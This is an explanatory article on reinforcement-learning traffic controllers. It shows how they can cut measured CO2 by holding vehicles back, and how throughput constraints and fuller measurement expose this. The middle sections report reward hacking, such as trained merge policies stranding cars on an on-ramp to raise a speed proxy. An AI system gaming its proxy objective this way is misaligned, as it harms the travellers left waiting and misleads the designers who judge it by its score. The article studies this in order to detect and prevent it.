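# Throughput constraints in learned traffic control: preventing emission cuts gained by slowing traffic

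## Traffic control by reinforcement learning: the terms and one worked case

Learned traffic control uses machine learning to decide how vehicles move through a road network, either by setting the speed of some vehicles or by setting the traffic signals. One aim is to lower carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions. A car that idles at a red light and then accelerates away burns fuel that a smoother approach would have saved. Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Metropolitan Carbon Emissions with Dynamic Eco-driving at Scale*, put this waste at up to 14.6% of the CO2 from land transport in the United States, an estimate they call crude. But emissions on a stretch of road also fall when fewer vehicles get through it, and the emission total alone doesn't show whether the cut came from smoother driving or from fewer vehicles. A throughput constraint requires a controller to cut emissions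 while letting at least as many vehicles through as before.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program tries out decisions, receives a score for each, and over many repetitions shifts towards decisions that score well. For example, a signal at a crossroads might choose every ten seconds which road gets the green light. The *state* is the traffic situation when the signal chooses, including how many vehicles are waiting on each road, which light is green, and how long it has been green. The *action* is which road gets the green light next. The *reward* is a number the designer assigns to the result, such as minus one for every vehicle still waiting. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in a given state. It is often a neural network, and it is the only one of the four that training changes.

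A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is the mathematical form of such a problem. It consists of the possible states and actions, the reward $r(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states, the probabilities with which an action in one state leads to each possible next state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so anything from the past that still matters (a queue left over from the last red, say) has to be part of the state. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total

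$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

over a horizon of $H$ steps. The discount factor sets how much the future counts. With ten-second steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, a queue five minutes away weighs about 74% as much as the same queue now; with $\gamma = 0.9$ it weighs about 4%, and a policy can push trouble five minutes ahead almost for free.

The reward $r$ is the only term in the formula that expresses the designer's intentions. If the reward does not count lost vehicles, they influence training only to the extent that they affect something it does count.

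### Two kinds of controller

An eco-driving controller sets the acceleration of some of the vehicles on the road. In MIT News' *New tool evaluates progress in reinforcement learning* (2025), Cathy Wu of MIT explains that there is no point in driving as fast as possible towards a red light, so the car coasts. Conventional cars behind it have to slow down too, so a few controlled vehicles can change the emissions of many others.

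Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues (2024), in *IntersectionZoo*, a benchmark that simulates 16,334 signalised intersections in ten US cities, treat each controlled vehicle as a decision-maker of its own. Its policy receives the vehicle's speed, its distance to the signal, the colour of the light and the time left in the current phase, and the speeds and distances of the vehicles ahead and behind in its own and the neighbouring lanes. The action is an acceleration or deceleration; a separate rule-based program handles lane changes. In its simplest form the reward for vehicle $i$ at time $t$ is

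$$r_t^i = v_t^i + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[v_t^i<\tau] + \beta\, e_t^i,$$

where $v$ is speed, the middle term switches on when the vehicle has all but stopped, and $e$ is the CO2 it emits. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ make stopping and emitting count against the vehicle. Researchers can also average the reward over the whole fleet, human drivers included. Speed is there to protect travel time. No term counts how many vehicles cross the intersection.

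A signal controller decides which traffic may go but does not control how vehicles drive. It acts on phases, which *VissimRL* (2026) defines as sets of traffic movements that can proceed at the same time without conflict. It usually lengthens or shortens a phase or switches to another one. In *CROSS* (2026), for example, the state holds five numbers for each movement and records which movements each phase releases. The action picks one phase for a preset duration, and the reward penalises long queues. Because the controller follows no fixed cycle, it can skip a phase that nobody needs. This makes it more adaptable, but the action rules alone do not guarantee that a side road gets a green light. Rewards vary considerably between studies. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) lists delay, throughput and queue reduction among the usual objectives,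 and according to *VissimRL* most studies use a weighted sum of several indicators.

Either kind of controller can reduce measured emissions by *holding*, which means keeping vehicles back when the road has room for them. An eco-driving policy can do this by making the car at the head of a line crawl, and a signal policy can do it by leaving an approach on red. The next section describes documented cases of both.

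### The simulated road

A policy drives badly early in training and needs many attempts to improve. A single run in *IntersectionZoo* took 5,000 episodes of 1,000 time steps each. Researchers therefore train policies in simulation, and the eco-driving work relies on three pieces of software.

SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility) is an open-source traffic simulator from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). It moves every vehicle individually along its own route through a road network, according to DLR's *SUMO at a Glance*. The Intelligent Driver Model simulates human drivers. The version introduced in Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing's *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* calculates a driver's acceleration from the vehicle's own speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the difference in speed between the two. MOVES (Motor Vehicle Emission Simulator) is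 the US Environmental Protection Agency's model for estimating the greenhouse gases and pollutants that vehicles emit.

MOVES takes about three minutes per traffic scenario, far too slow for a million of them, so Jayawardana and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce its output. Their 2024 papers predate the current version, EPA's *MOVES6* (2026), which brought, among other changes, new energy consumption rates for cars of model years 2017 to 2024. The update may change the estimated grams emitted per vehicle, but it should affect percentage savings less, since both sides of the comparison use the same emission model.

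That comparison is always with a *status quo baseline*, the existing driving or signal control in a simulation of the same scenario. For eco-driving, the baseline is a road full of vehicles that follow the Intelligent Driver Model. The model's time headway is the number of seconds a driver likes to keep behind the next vehicle. Treiber and colleagues use it to set how much traffic a stretch of road can carry, so a headway that is too long gives a baseline with too little throughput, which almost any policy will match. In *IntersectionZoo*, Jayawardana and colleagues calibrated the model on drone recordings of real arterial roads. But their signals run on the best fixed-time plan found by exhaustive search, and a real intersection may well do worse.

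### Throughput, demand, capacity and saturation

*Throughput* is the number of vehicles that pass an intersection or leave a network in a stated period. *Demand* is the number whose drivers want to do so in that period. Traffic engineers often use "volume" for the number of vehicles an intersection serves. The National Academies Press's *Signal Timing Manual* warns against confusing volume with demand, because a count at the stop line leaves out vehicles still in the queue.

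*Capacity* is the greatest rate at which vehicles can pass under prevailing conditions. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Signal Timing Under Saturated Conditions* locates it in practice at the point where throughput stops rising as demand rises. Demand beyond that point causes *saturation*, which is visible on the street as a queue that remains at the end of green and grows from one cycle to the next. A leftover queue in a single cycle is weak evidence of saturation, because ordinary variation in arrivals can also cause one.

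Suppose a lane could discharge 1,800 vehicles an hour if its light were always green, but the light is green only half the time. The lane's capacity is then roughly 900 vehicles an hour. If 700 vehicles arrive in an hour, they all get through, but if 1,000 arrive, only 900 do and the queue grows by 100. That growth reflects poor control only if a better use of green time would have served those 100 vehicles.

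Below saturation, however, throughput tracks demand over any period long enough to even out the signal cycles, so a lasting shortfall against the status quo suggests that the controller is the cause. Jayawardana and colleagues assume in *IntersectionZoo* that traffic flow is not at saturation.

### Two meanings of "CMDP"

CMDP stands for two unrelated things, and both appear in work on vehicles. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) used it for a family of MDPs that differ in some fixed circumstance, called the context. Its example was a website whose visitors differ in age, location and device. In the eco-driving papers, the context is the intersection, including its lane lengths, speed limit, signal plan and share of controlled vehicles. Each combination gives one MDP, and Jayawardana and colleagues look for policies that do well across many of them,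 including intersections not seen in training.

In the literature on safe reinforcement learning, the C in CMDP means "constrained". *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) uses it in this sense throughout. The goal in a constrained MDP is to find the policy with the highest reward among those that keep some other expected total, such as a count of safety violations, within a set limit. A paper's subject doesn't settle which meaning of CMDP applies, because *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) is about autonomous driving and also uses the term to mean a constrained MDP.

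A contextual MDP has no constraints. If an eco-driving paper uses "CMDP" in this sense and a reader takes it to mean "constrained MDP", the reader will wrongly assume that the policy was trained with a throughput guarantee.

### One hour, four policies

In an invented example, 1,000 vehicles arrive at a single intersection in one hour, and the road can take them all. Under the status quo, all 1,000 get through and emit 250 kg of CO2. A *smoothing* policy times the approach of vehicles so that fewer of them stop. It also serves all 1,000, but emissions fall to 215 kg. A *holding* policy keeps 100 vehicles back and serves 900, and recorded emissions are 171 kg. *Partial holding* combines the two methods, serving 980 vehicles with emissions of 210 kg.

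| Policy | Vehicles served | Total CO2 | Change in total | CO2 per vehicle served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 1,000 | 250 kg | – | 250 g |
| Smoothing | 1,000 | 215 kg | −14.0% | 215 g |
| Partial holding | 980 | 210 kg | −16.0% | 214.3 g |
| Holding | 900 | 171 kg | −31.6% | 190 g |

The 14% saving from smoothing is realistic; Jayawardana and colleagues report savings of 11 to 22% at city intersections. Holding cuts total emissions by more than twice as much. A controller rewarded only for reducing total CO2 would therefore move towards holding, even with no fault in the training.

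Dividing emissions by the number of vehicles served does not fix the problem here, even though it means a policy gains nothing merely from serving fewer. Holding still scores better, at 190 g per vehicle against 215 g for smoothing.

The reason is a piece of arithmetic about averages. Start from a policy that serves $N$ vehicles with total emissions $E$, and suppose that a second policy serves $\Delta N$ fewer and emits $\Delta E$ less. Its emissions per vehicle are lower whenever

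$$\frac{\Delta E}{\Delta N} > \frac{E}{N},$$

that is, whenever the saving per missing vehicle exceeds the old average. Compared with smoothing, holding loses 100 vehicles and saves 44 kg, or 440 g for each vehicle lost. The average was 215 g. Division by vehicles served would protect throughput only if each missing vehicle took no more than an average share of emissions with it.

On a busy road, keeping out the last hundred of 1,000 vehicles would probably cut measured emissions by more than a tenth. Those vehicles add their own exhaust, and they also lengthen the queues and make other drivers stop and restart. The measurements may miss what the hundred vehicles emit while they wait, or when they finally drive, if this happens off the measured road or outside the measured hour.

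Partial holding is the harder policy to detect. Compared with smoothing, it lets 20 fewer vehicles through and emits 5 kg less. That saving is 250 g per missing vehicle, just enough to bring its average down to 214.3 g. It therefore beats smoothing on both emission figures, though only slightly on the second, while 2% of the traffic fails to get through. A shortfall of 20 vehicles in 1,000 is also small enough to be mistaken for ordinary variation between simulated hours.

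## How a controller lowers measured emissions by holding traffic back

Training can only use what the simulator measures, so designers choose a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want, such as the CO2 emitted on a stretch of road within an hour. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy objective while doing worse on the intended one. Holding traffic back is a form of reward hacking, and simple arithmetic shows when it improves the proxy score.

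### When a waiting car is cheaper than a moving one

Take a single car at a stop line, with invented but plausible figures. Idling, it emits 0.5 g of CO2 per second. Crossing the intersection and driving off the measured road would cost 250 g, the status quo average in the four-policy example. If fewer than 500 seconds of the measured hour remain, the car adds less to the total by standing there until the end. In general, holding a car lowers the measured total whenever

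$$e_{\text{idle}}\,T < E_{\text{own}} + E_{\text{others}},$$

where $T$ is the time left in the measurement, $E_{\text{own}}$ is what the car would emit on the rest of its trip, and $E_{\text{others}}$ is the extra it would cause by making other drivers brake and speed up again. If the engine switches off at a standstill, the left side is close to zero and holding pays at any time.

A longer simulation doesn't necessarily help, because the discount factor $\gamma$ gives later emissions less weight. Suppose the controller decides every ten seconds, a car emits 5 g per step while idling, and the trip's 250 g are counted in a single step. The discounted total is 250 g if the car leaves now and $5 + 250\gamma$ g if it waits one step first. Waiting gives the lower total when $5 < 250(1-\gamma)$, or $\gamma < 0.98$. The car therefore leaves if $\gamma = 0.99$, but if $\gamma = 0.9$ it waits, and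 it never leaves because the comparison is the same at every step.

A penalty for stopping, like the one in the *IntersectionZoo* reward, discourages waiting, but it doesn't apply to a car that creeps along just above the threshold speed.

### The on-ramp experiment

The clearest documented case of a policy learning to hold traffic back comes from a simulated highway merge in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). The paper studies how reward hacking depends on the capability of the trained policy. In the simulation, cars from an on-ramp try to join a highway. The Intelligent Driver Model drives most of the cars, and the policy sets the acceleration of the rest. The policy receives the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars directly ahead and behind.

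The true reward favoured short commutes and, to limit carbon emissions, little acceleration. The proxy replaced commute time with average vehicle speed, which looks harmless because fast traffic normally means short trips. Pan and colleagues trained policies on the proxy and scored them on the true reward.

They repeated this with neural networks of different sizes. Each policy had one network to choose accelerations and another to predict future reward, and they changed the width and depth of both together. Across the paper's four kinds of task (traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game), the number of parameters varied by two to four orders of magnitude.

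Small networks learned to merge the controlled cars, which slowed the highway cars slightly. Networks above a certain size learned to stop the controlled cars on the ramp and leave them there. Average speed rose because highway cars greatly outnumber ramp cars and no longer had to make room for merging cars. Commute times rose steeply because the people on the ramp were stuck. Pan and colleagues call such a jump a *phase transition*, in which the proxy reward climbs quickly at a threshold size while the true reward drops. These jumps are hard to predict from smaller networks.

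A controller rewarded for the sum of vehicle speeds can gain by stopping a car. For example, if 40 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, all capable of 20 m/s, stopping the ramp car lowers the sum by 20 m/s. The sum still rises overall if each highway car gains more than 0.5 m/s. The loss stays at 20 m/s however long the ramp car is stopped, even though its commute time keeps growing.

The outcome recurred across several trained policies. Pan and colleagues assembled 23 policies trained on the average-speed proxy, leaving out ambiguous ones, and one of the researchers labelled 7 as problematic based on true reward. For a second proxy, which measured speed only near the merge, 9 of 16 policies were labelled problematic. This proxy resembles an emission total for a limited stretch of road, because in both cases harm can move outside the measured area. When the researchers let the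 policy choose accelerations in smaller increments, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell.

### What carries over to emissions

The experiment rewarded speed, so it doesn't prove that a policy trained on CO2 would find the same strategy, or show how large its network would have to be. But the mechanism carries over, because a score pooled over all vehicles lets small gains for many outweigh a complete loss to a few. If anything, an emission total makes this easier, because a stationary car lowers the average speed but adds very little CO2.

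A speed term is therefore also weak protection against holding traffic back. In the simplest *IntersectionZoo* reward, each vehicle's reward depends on its own speed, so a controlled car that stops lowers its own reward. When researchers average that reward over the fleet, a policy can offset the loss from stopping some cars with gains from others, as the on-ramp policies did.

Reward terms for smooth and safe driving do not prevent this either. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) gives the formula of a standard reward for this merge, which combines closeness to a target speed with two penalties. The penalty for following too closely skips any controlled car whose speed is zero, and the penalty for hard acceleration is zero for a stationary car, so a car stuck on the ramp incurs neither.

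### Later results from the same merge

Other researchers have since used the merge to test remedies. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) treats average speed as a sensible proxy as long as people drive normally. Under a simulated "base policy" modelled on human driving, higher average speed went with shorter commutes, but this correlation broke down when a policy was trained on the proxy. The paper therefore defines reward hacking as optimising a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the base policy, and getting a lower true reward than the base policy achieves.

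Pan and colleagues had measured the same relationship under their own trained networks and found the only negative correlation in their study. The two findings are consistent because the correlation depends on what controls the traffic. Data showing that low emissions accompany good flow in existing traffic are therefore weak evidence of what a trained controller will do.

The human-like base policy had a true reward of −2,280, where values closer to zero are better. The policy trained on the proxy alone got −57,380, about 25 times as bad, while training on the true reward gave −930. These are medians over five training runs.

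Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalizing the learned policy for departing from the base policy, based on how often each one visits each combination of state and action. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so a policy that does so receives a large penalty. The best version reached −1,150, better than the base policy and close to the result of training on the true reward. Another version had a similar median of −1,340 but a standard deviation of 22,600 across the five runs, so at least one run must have performed very badly.

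This penalty would probably catch a car that never merges. It is less likely to catch partial holding, because people do approach red lights slowly and a 2% shortfall doesn't require behaviour that is rare on real roads. The definition of reward hacking can also miss unserved vehicles. If the true reward is a weighted sum of emissions and travel time, a policy that leaves a few vehicles unserved but saves enough CO2 can still beat the base policy. It then doesn't count as reward hacking, even though it breaks a requirement to serve everyone.

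*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead trains the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable reward function whose correlation with the proxy has an assumed value $r$. Its scores can't be compared with Laidlaw's because the baselines differ. On the true reward, the reference policy scored −1,004, the new method scored −750, and a variant that assumes a reward built from known quantities such as speed and commute time scored −675. The older penalty method scored slightly higher, at −666, but did worse in the worst case, which the new method was designed to improve.

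In their results, the policy with the highest proxy score, 1,547, ranked only third of four on the true reward, so choosing by proxy score would not have picked the best policy. The result also depended heavily on the assumed $r$. Of nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, only 0.3 and 0.4 gave a policy better than the reference, and at 0.1 the true reward fell to −1,428.

Both papers assume that the designer can't observe the true reward during training. That is too pessimistic for throughput, since a simulator can count the vehicles that get through. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constrained training merely moves the difficulty from designing a reward to designing constraints. This objection applies when nobody can say exactly what to constrain, but much less when the missing quantity is a vehicle count.

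Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the merge to test whether language models can help people write reward functions without running the simulator. One of their two targets for the traffic task is mean speed, the flawed proxy from the original experiment. When they gave a language model a highly detailed description of that target, the reward it wrote ranked 500 recorded trajectories exactly as mean speed does, for an agreement score of 1.00. With a description that a careful person might write, the score was 0.94. They didn't train policies on these rewards, but a faithful copy of mean speed would also carry its incentive to block the ramp, and a high agreement score would not reveal that problem.

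### Signals trained on CO2

Because average speed can be a risky proxy for emissions, a designer might reward low CO2 directly. *Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control* (Schumacher, Adriano and Giese, 2023) tested this at one intersection simulated in SUMO. Every five seconds, the controller gave green to either north–south or east–west traffic. Demand stayed at the intersection's capacity in one scenario, while in the other it varied and exceeded capacity for a time.

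With the CO2 reward, emissions fell during the first simulated hour of training, then levelled off well above what a controller rewarded for vehicle speed achieved. Rewarding short queues led to the same early plateau. Rewarding gentle braking didn't reduce emissions at all, and episodes with better braking scores tended to have higher CO2 emissions (a rank correlation of 0.51).

Speed worked fairly well as a reward. Weighting queue length and braking equally produced the lowest emissions, although each had failed on its own. When nearly all the weight was on one of them, the combination did no better than that measure alone. Combining queue length with speed helped only when queue length had little or no weight.

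Schumacher and colleagues suspect that the CO2 and queue rewards set too easy a target, so the controller stuck with what it learned in the first episode. Training was also short, at about 21,800 decisions, or some 30 simulated hours, compared with 5,000 episodes for a run in *IntersectionZoo*. The experiment therefore shows that a CO2 reward can work poorly when training is short, but not that it can't work at all.

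These results bear only indirectly on holding and aren't evidence that it happened. A designer who finds that a controller trains badly on a CO2 reward will use a substitute, and every substitute can be gamed in its own way. If the substitute is braking, for example, a signal could score well by leaving queued cars on red, because they don't brake while they stand idling. This may be why braking and emissions moved in opposite directions, contrary to what the designers wanted. Measuring emissions in grams per hour, as these experiments did, wouldn't reveal that a controller served fewer cars either. With demand at the limit of what the intersection can serve, there would always be cars to hold.

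### Slow cars that block the intersection behind them

Vehicles can also be left out of the emissions measurement when the controller gets no reward for leaving them out. *An Extensive Investigation of an Eco-Approach Controller* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2019) tested a system that advises automated cars how fast to approach a signal. The system calculates each speed profile from a traffic model rather than learning what to do. It prioritises flow over fuel savings by requiring each car to reach the stop line at the earliest green moment that a minimum gap behind the previous car allows, and it minimises fuel use only within that limit.

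The safeguard worked at a single intersection, where throughput changed by between −2.8% and +3.0% across all settings and fuel savings reached 49%. Jiang and colleagues then placed two signals in a row. The automated cars began to slow down 300 m before the second signal, and each slowdown travelled backwards through the cars behind. In heavy traffic the slowdown sometimes reached the first intersection, where cars with a green light could not move forward. The researchers call this a *gating effect*.

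The table gives Jiang and colleagues' results for a corridor where all cars were automated and each signal was green 30% of the time. Demand is shown relative to capacity.

| Distance between signals | Demand | Change in throughput | Fuel saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 m | 0.6 | −0.7% | 39.9% |
| 320 m | 1.0 | −12.9% | 28.1% |
| 600 m | 0.6 | +0.7% | 3.9% |
| 600 m | 1.0 | +0.4% | 8.2% |

When the signals were 320 m apart, the slowdown had only 20 m to die out before it reached the first intersection, and in heavy traffic one car in eight failed to get through. Spacing the signals 600 m apart gave it 300 m and eliminated the loss. With 320 m spacing and only half the cars automated, the loss was 7.9%.

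Jiang and colleagues attribute the size of the fuel saving largely to the timing of the two signals, which determines how many cars could have driven through without slowing anyway. The table doesn't support attributing the 28.1% saving in heavy traffic to the missing cars, because at lighter demand the short corridor saved more fuel and lost almost no cars. The heavy-traffic result still can't be used as evidence of a fuel benefit, because nobody knows how much fuel the missing cars would have burned.

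Jiang and colleagues also designed their controller with more care for traffic flow than most. They report from a review of earlier work that systems which minimise each car's fuel use separately considerably harm traffic flow near saturation, and sometimes raise fuel consumption there too.

Gentle acceleration can also reduce throughput at the front of the queue. Suppose ten cars wait 7.5 m apart, so the tenth is 67.5 m from the stop line. From a standstill, covering a distance $d$ at constant acceleration $a$ takes $\sqrt{2d/a}$ seconds. Once it starts to move, the tenth car therefore takes 8.2 seconds to reach the line at 2 m/s² and 11.6 seconds at 1 m/s². A queue typically releases about one car every two seconds, so if all ten cars just clear the green at 2 m/s², two are left behind at 1 m/s². Gentle acceleration does not reduce throughput when the green is longer than the queue needs.

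### Holding in signal optimisation

Transport engineers met the problem before anyone trained a controller by trial and error. In the *cell transmission model*, a standard way of calculating traffic flow, the road consists of short cells. The number of vehicles that move from one cell to the next in a time step is

$$y = \min\{\,n,\; Q,\; S\,\},$$

where $n$ is the number of vehicles ready to move, $Q$ is the most that can cross in one step, and $S$ is the space ahead. With 12 vehicles ready, a limit of 10 and space for 15, ten vehicles move.

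Linear programming, a fast and widely used optimisation method, can't handle an equation that contains a minimum. The usual workaround is to require only that $y$ be no larger than each of the three numbers. In the example, the program may then pick any value from 0 to 10. It can hold vehicles at a green light with open road ahead whenever that improves its objective, which engineers call *traffic holding*. When the objective is total travel time, holding often gains nothing, though it can help where two streams merge and one makes way for the other. When the objective is emissions, the inequality from the beginning of this section applies, and the program's optimal plan may be to hold every vehicle.

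Part of such a plan would fail on a real street, because drivers go when they have a green light and a clear road. Learned controllers differ because every conventional car in a simulator like SUMO also moves when it can, so a controller trained there can hold traffic only by means that also work outside the simulator.

### Telling an exploit from a side effect

The on-ramp policies and the two-signal corridor both lost vehicles, but for different reasons. Training taught the on-ramp policies to lose vehicles because stuck cars raised the score. In the corridor, slow driving caused the loss, and nothing in the design rewarded it. Moving the point where cars begin to slow down can fix the problem in the corridor, but a policy that scores higher when vehicles go missing will tend to learn another way of losing them.

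Vehicle trajectories and queue records usually allow a fair guess at which of the two has happened:

| What to look at | Exploited flaw | Side effect of slow driving |
|---|---|---|
| Road ahead of the slow car | Open, often with a green light | A red light or a queue that the car is timing its approach to |
| Gap to the car in front | Keeps growing | Closes again by the stop line |
| Demand | Loss persists in light traffic | Loss appears near saturation |
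| Queues | One ramp or side road fills up and never clears | A slowdown moves backwards and blocks the previous intersection, or the queue starts sluggishly at green |
| Course of training | Loss deepens as the score improves | Loss shows no steady relation to the score |

No single row is conclusive. A queue that never clears may be caused by too much demand, in which case one will also form under the status quo baseline. A learned controller can also turn one kind of slowdown into the other. If a slowdown happens to block the previous intersection and the blocked cars stay off the measured road, recorded emissions fall, and further training will reinforce whatever caused the slowdown. It therefore helps to examine saved versions of a policy from several stages of training, not just the final one.

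Automatic detection has had mixed success. Pan and colleagues tested several detectors that flagged bad policies solely by how far their choice of actions differed from a trusted policy's. For the average-speed version of the merge, the chance that a detector rated a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one was 53%, 55% or 71%, depending on the method, where guessing would give 50%. Counting the cars standing on the ramp is a much easier way to spot the problem, and the next section explains how to do it.

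## Measuring throughput, delay and emissions so that losses show

A simulator tracks every vehicle at every moment, so a held car is easy to find. Analysts still leave it out of the results when they measure too small an area, stop measuring too early, or count only finished trips.

### Where to count, for how long and against what

In *IntersectionZoo*, Jayawardana and colleagues count the vehicles that cross the intersection during an episode. That number means little until it is compared with another. Suppose an analyst compares it with arrivals on the approach road. A queue that has grown back beyond the approach is then missing from both counts, and the controller seems to serve everyone who comes. The two-signal corridor in the previous section could mislead an analyst in this way, because the blocked cars were standing at the first signal and not at the second. A safer comparison starts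 from the vehicles scheduled to make the trip:

$$N_{\text{scheduled}} = N_{\text{left}} + N_{\text{inside}} + N_{\text{outside}}.$$

Here $N_{\text{left}}$ is the number of cars that got through, $N_{\text{inside}}$ the number still on the measured road, and $N_{\text{outside}}$ the number waiting to get onto it. Only $N_{\text{left}}$ is throughput. A controller can move cars between the other two groups without getting any more through.

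The measured area should therefore extend past the longest queue. In their city-scale study, Jayawardana and colleagues also simulate the neighbouring intersections, where nobody eco-drives, and check whether waiting times rise at the intersection upstream of the controlled one.

The measurement period matters as much as the measurement location. An episode of 1,000 steps lasts a little over eight minutes at half a second per step, the usual setting in *IntersectionZoo*. At 1,000 vehicles an hour, about 139 arrive in that time, and a 30-second red light at the end can hold back eight of them. This matters little for eco-driving, since both sides of the comparison have the same signal plan. For a learned signal controller, the count can shift by 6% depending on which light is green when the episode ends.

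In the Texas Department of Transportation's guidance for traffic modellers, *13.6.4 Integrating Unmet Demand into a Microsimulation Model* recommends extending the network to hold the longest queues and says that an analysis typically begins before congestion sets in and ends after it clears. One way to apply this to a learned controller is to record throughput at the end of a fixed hour, then stop adding vehicles and let the simulation run until the road is empty. By then every policy has served the same cars, so the policies' total CO2 and travel time are directly comparable. The run needs a time limit, because a policy like the one on the highway ramp would never empty the road.

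The status quo baseline needs to have the same departure schedule, cover the same area and be timed the same way. Traffic also varies at random between runs, so Jayawardana and colleagues simulate each scenario five times and average the results.

The emissions total should cover every car, because a controller judged only on its own cars could save fuel at the expense of the conventional cars behind them. The objective in *IntersectionZoo* accordingly sums over both groups. The total also has to include cars that are still waiting, which standard simulator output tends to leave out.

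### Cars that are scheduled but not on the road

When the entrance to a simulated road is full, the simulator holds the next car in a list, where it takes up no space and burns no fuel. TxDOT's *13.6 Unmet Demand* uses the term *unmet demand* for vehicles that were due to travel through a network in a given period but couldn't because capacity was limited. TxDOT's *13.6.3 Estimating Unmet Demand* warns that a model doesn't track vehicles it has denied entry, which may make its results inaccurate.

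A controller that holds traffic close to the entrance can create such a list by itself. The simulated road may then look better as the real situation gets worse, because the extra cars are no longer on it to form a queue.

SUMO records the missing cars, though not always by default. Its *Statistic Output* reports how many vehicles entered the network ("inserted"), how many were still driving at the end ("running") and how many were still waiting to enter ("waiting"). It also lists teleportations, in which SUMO removes a stuck vehicle from a jam and puts it back further along its route, so an arrival count can include cars that the controller never let through.

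According to SUMO's *TripInfo*, the program adds an entry to the file of individual trips only when a vehicle arrives, and the entry includes the trip's CO2 only if the user has switched on emission recording. A car still queueing at the end leaves no entry unless the user sets the "write-unfinished" option. Even then, a car that never entered the network has no simulated emissions, so the analyst has to estimate them separately.

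For travel time, SUMO gives a formula that includes both groups:

$$T = N_{\text{inserted}}\,(\bar{t}_{\text{trip}} + \bar{t}_{\text{depart}}) + N_{\text{waiting}}\,\bar{t}_{\text{waiting}}.$$

The three averages are the time on the road, the time that inserted cars waited before entering, and the time that cars still outside have waited so far. Suppose that under the holding policy from the four-policy example, 900 cars enter without waiting and take 100 seconds each, while 100 cars wait outside for an average of 30 minutes. The total is 90,000 + 180,000 = 270,000 seconds, or 270 seconds per scheduled car. Averaging only the finished trips would give 100 seconds.

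On a real street nobody has a list of scheduled cars. TxDOT suggests estimating the number of unserved vehicles by dividing the length of their queue by the space each one takes up, typically 25 to 50 feet. A 2,500-foot queue could hold 50 to 100 vehicles, so it is worth measuring spacing locally.

### What the waiting cars emit

The holding policy served 900 of 1,000 vehicles and recorded 171 kg of CO2, against 250 kg under the status quo. If the 100 held cars arrived evenly over the hour and waited until its end, they waited 30 minutes on average. At an assumed 30 g of CO2 a minute, they emitted

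$$100 \times 30 \times 30\ \text{g} = 90\ \text{kg}.$$

This raises the total for holding from 171 to 261 kg. An apparent saving of 31.6% becomes an increase of 4.4%.

The assumed 30 g of CO2 a minute is on the low side for an idling car. The US Department of Energy lists idling fuel use of 0.16 gallons an hour for a compact petrol saloon and 0.39 for a large one, with air conditioning and other accessories off. EPA puts the CO2 from a gallon of petrol at about 8,887 g, so these cars emit roughly 24 and 58 g a minute. Argonne National Laboratory found a range of 0.2 to 0.5 gallons an hour for passenger vehicles, or 30 to 74 g a minute. The assumed figure also leaves out the extra fuel that cars burn creeping forward in a queue.

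| Idling rate | Added by 100 cars in 30 minutes | Total for holding | Wait at which the saving disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 g a minute (compact saloon) | 71 kg | 242 kg | 33 minutes |
| 30 g a minute (assumed) | 90 kg | 261 kg | 26 minutes |
| 58 g a minute (large saloon) | 173 kg | 344 kg | 14 minutes |

With compact cars alone, emissions after half an hour would still be slightly lower with holding than under the status quo. But the held drivers have yet to make their trips. At the status quo average of 250 g each, those trips add 25 kg and bring the compact-car total to 267 kg.

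Even complete accounting can't replace a throughput constraint. If every held car switches its engine off, the 90 kg disappear, and the total including the postponed trips is 171 + 25 = 196 kg, which is lower than the 215 kg of the smoothing policy. Holding would then reduce emissions, but it would make a hundred people wait half an hour. Whether that wait is acceptable is a decision about transport that can't be made from an emission total alone.

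### What to divide by

Researchers often divide emissions by another quantity to compare busy and quiet roads, and the choice of divisor can reverse a result. The next table applies four measures to the same invented hour, using the idling rate of 30 g a minute and assuming that each served car spends 100 seconds on the measured road under every policy.

| Measure | Status quo | Smoothing | Holding, waiting cars left out | Holding, waiting cars included |
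|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total CO2 | 250 kg | 215 kg | 171 kg | 261 kg |
| Per scheduled vehicle | 250 g | 215 g | 171 g | 261 g |
| Per served vehicle | 250 g | 215 g | 190 g | 290 g |
| Per vehicle per second | 2.50 g | 2.15 g | 1.90 g | 0.97 g |

Once the waiting cars are included, the first three measures all rank holding last. But including them makes holding look even better on emissions per vehicle per second, with a reduction of 61%. This is because an idling car emits little each second and contributes many seconds.

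*IntersectionZoo* describes its emission score as CO2 per vehicle in the main text but defines it as CO2 per vehicle per time step in the appendix. Anyone who follows the appendix has to rely entirely on the separate throughput count to detect whether traffic is being held back.

Emissions per kilometre can fall while emissions per trip rise, if a controller sends drivers on longer, smoother routes. The EPA gives about 400 g per mile for an average passenger vehicle, or roughly 250 g per kilometre. If a controller moves some drivers from a direct 1 km route at that rate to a smooth 1.4 km detour at 200 g per kilometre, their emissions per kilometre fall by 20%, but their emissions per trip rise from 250 to 280 g. On a single road where every car drives the same distance, emissions per kilometre behave like emissions per served vehicle.

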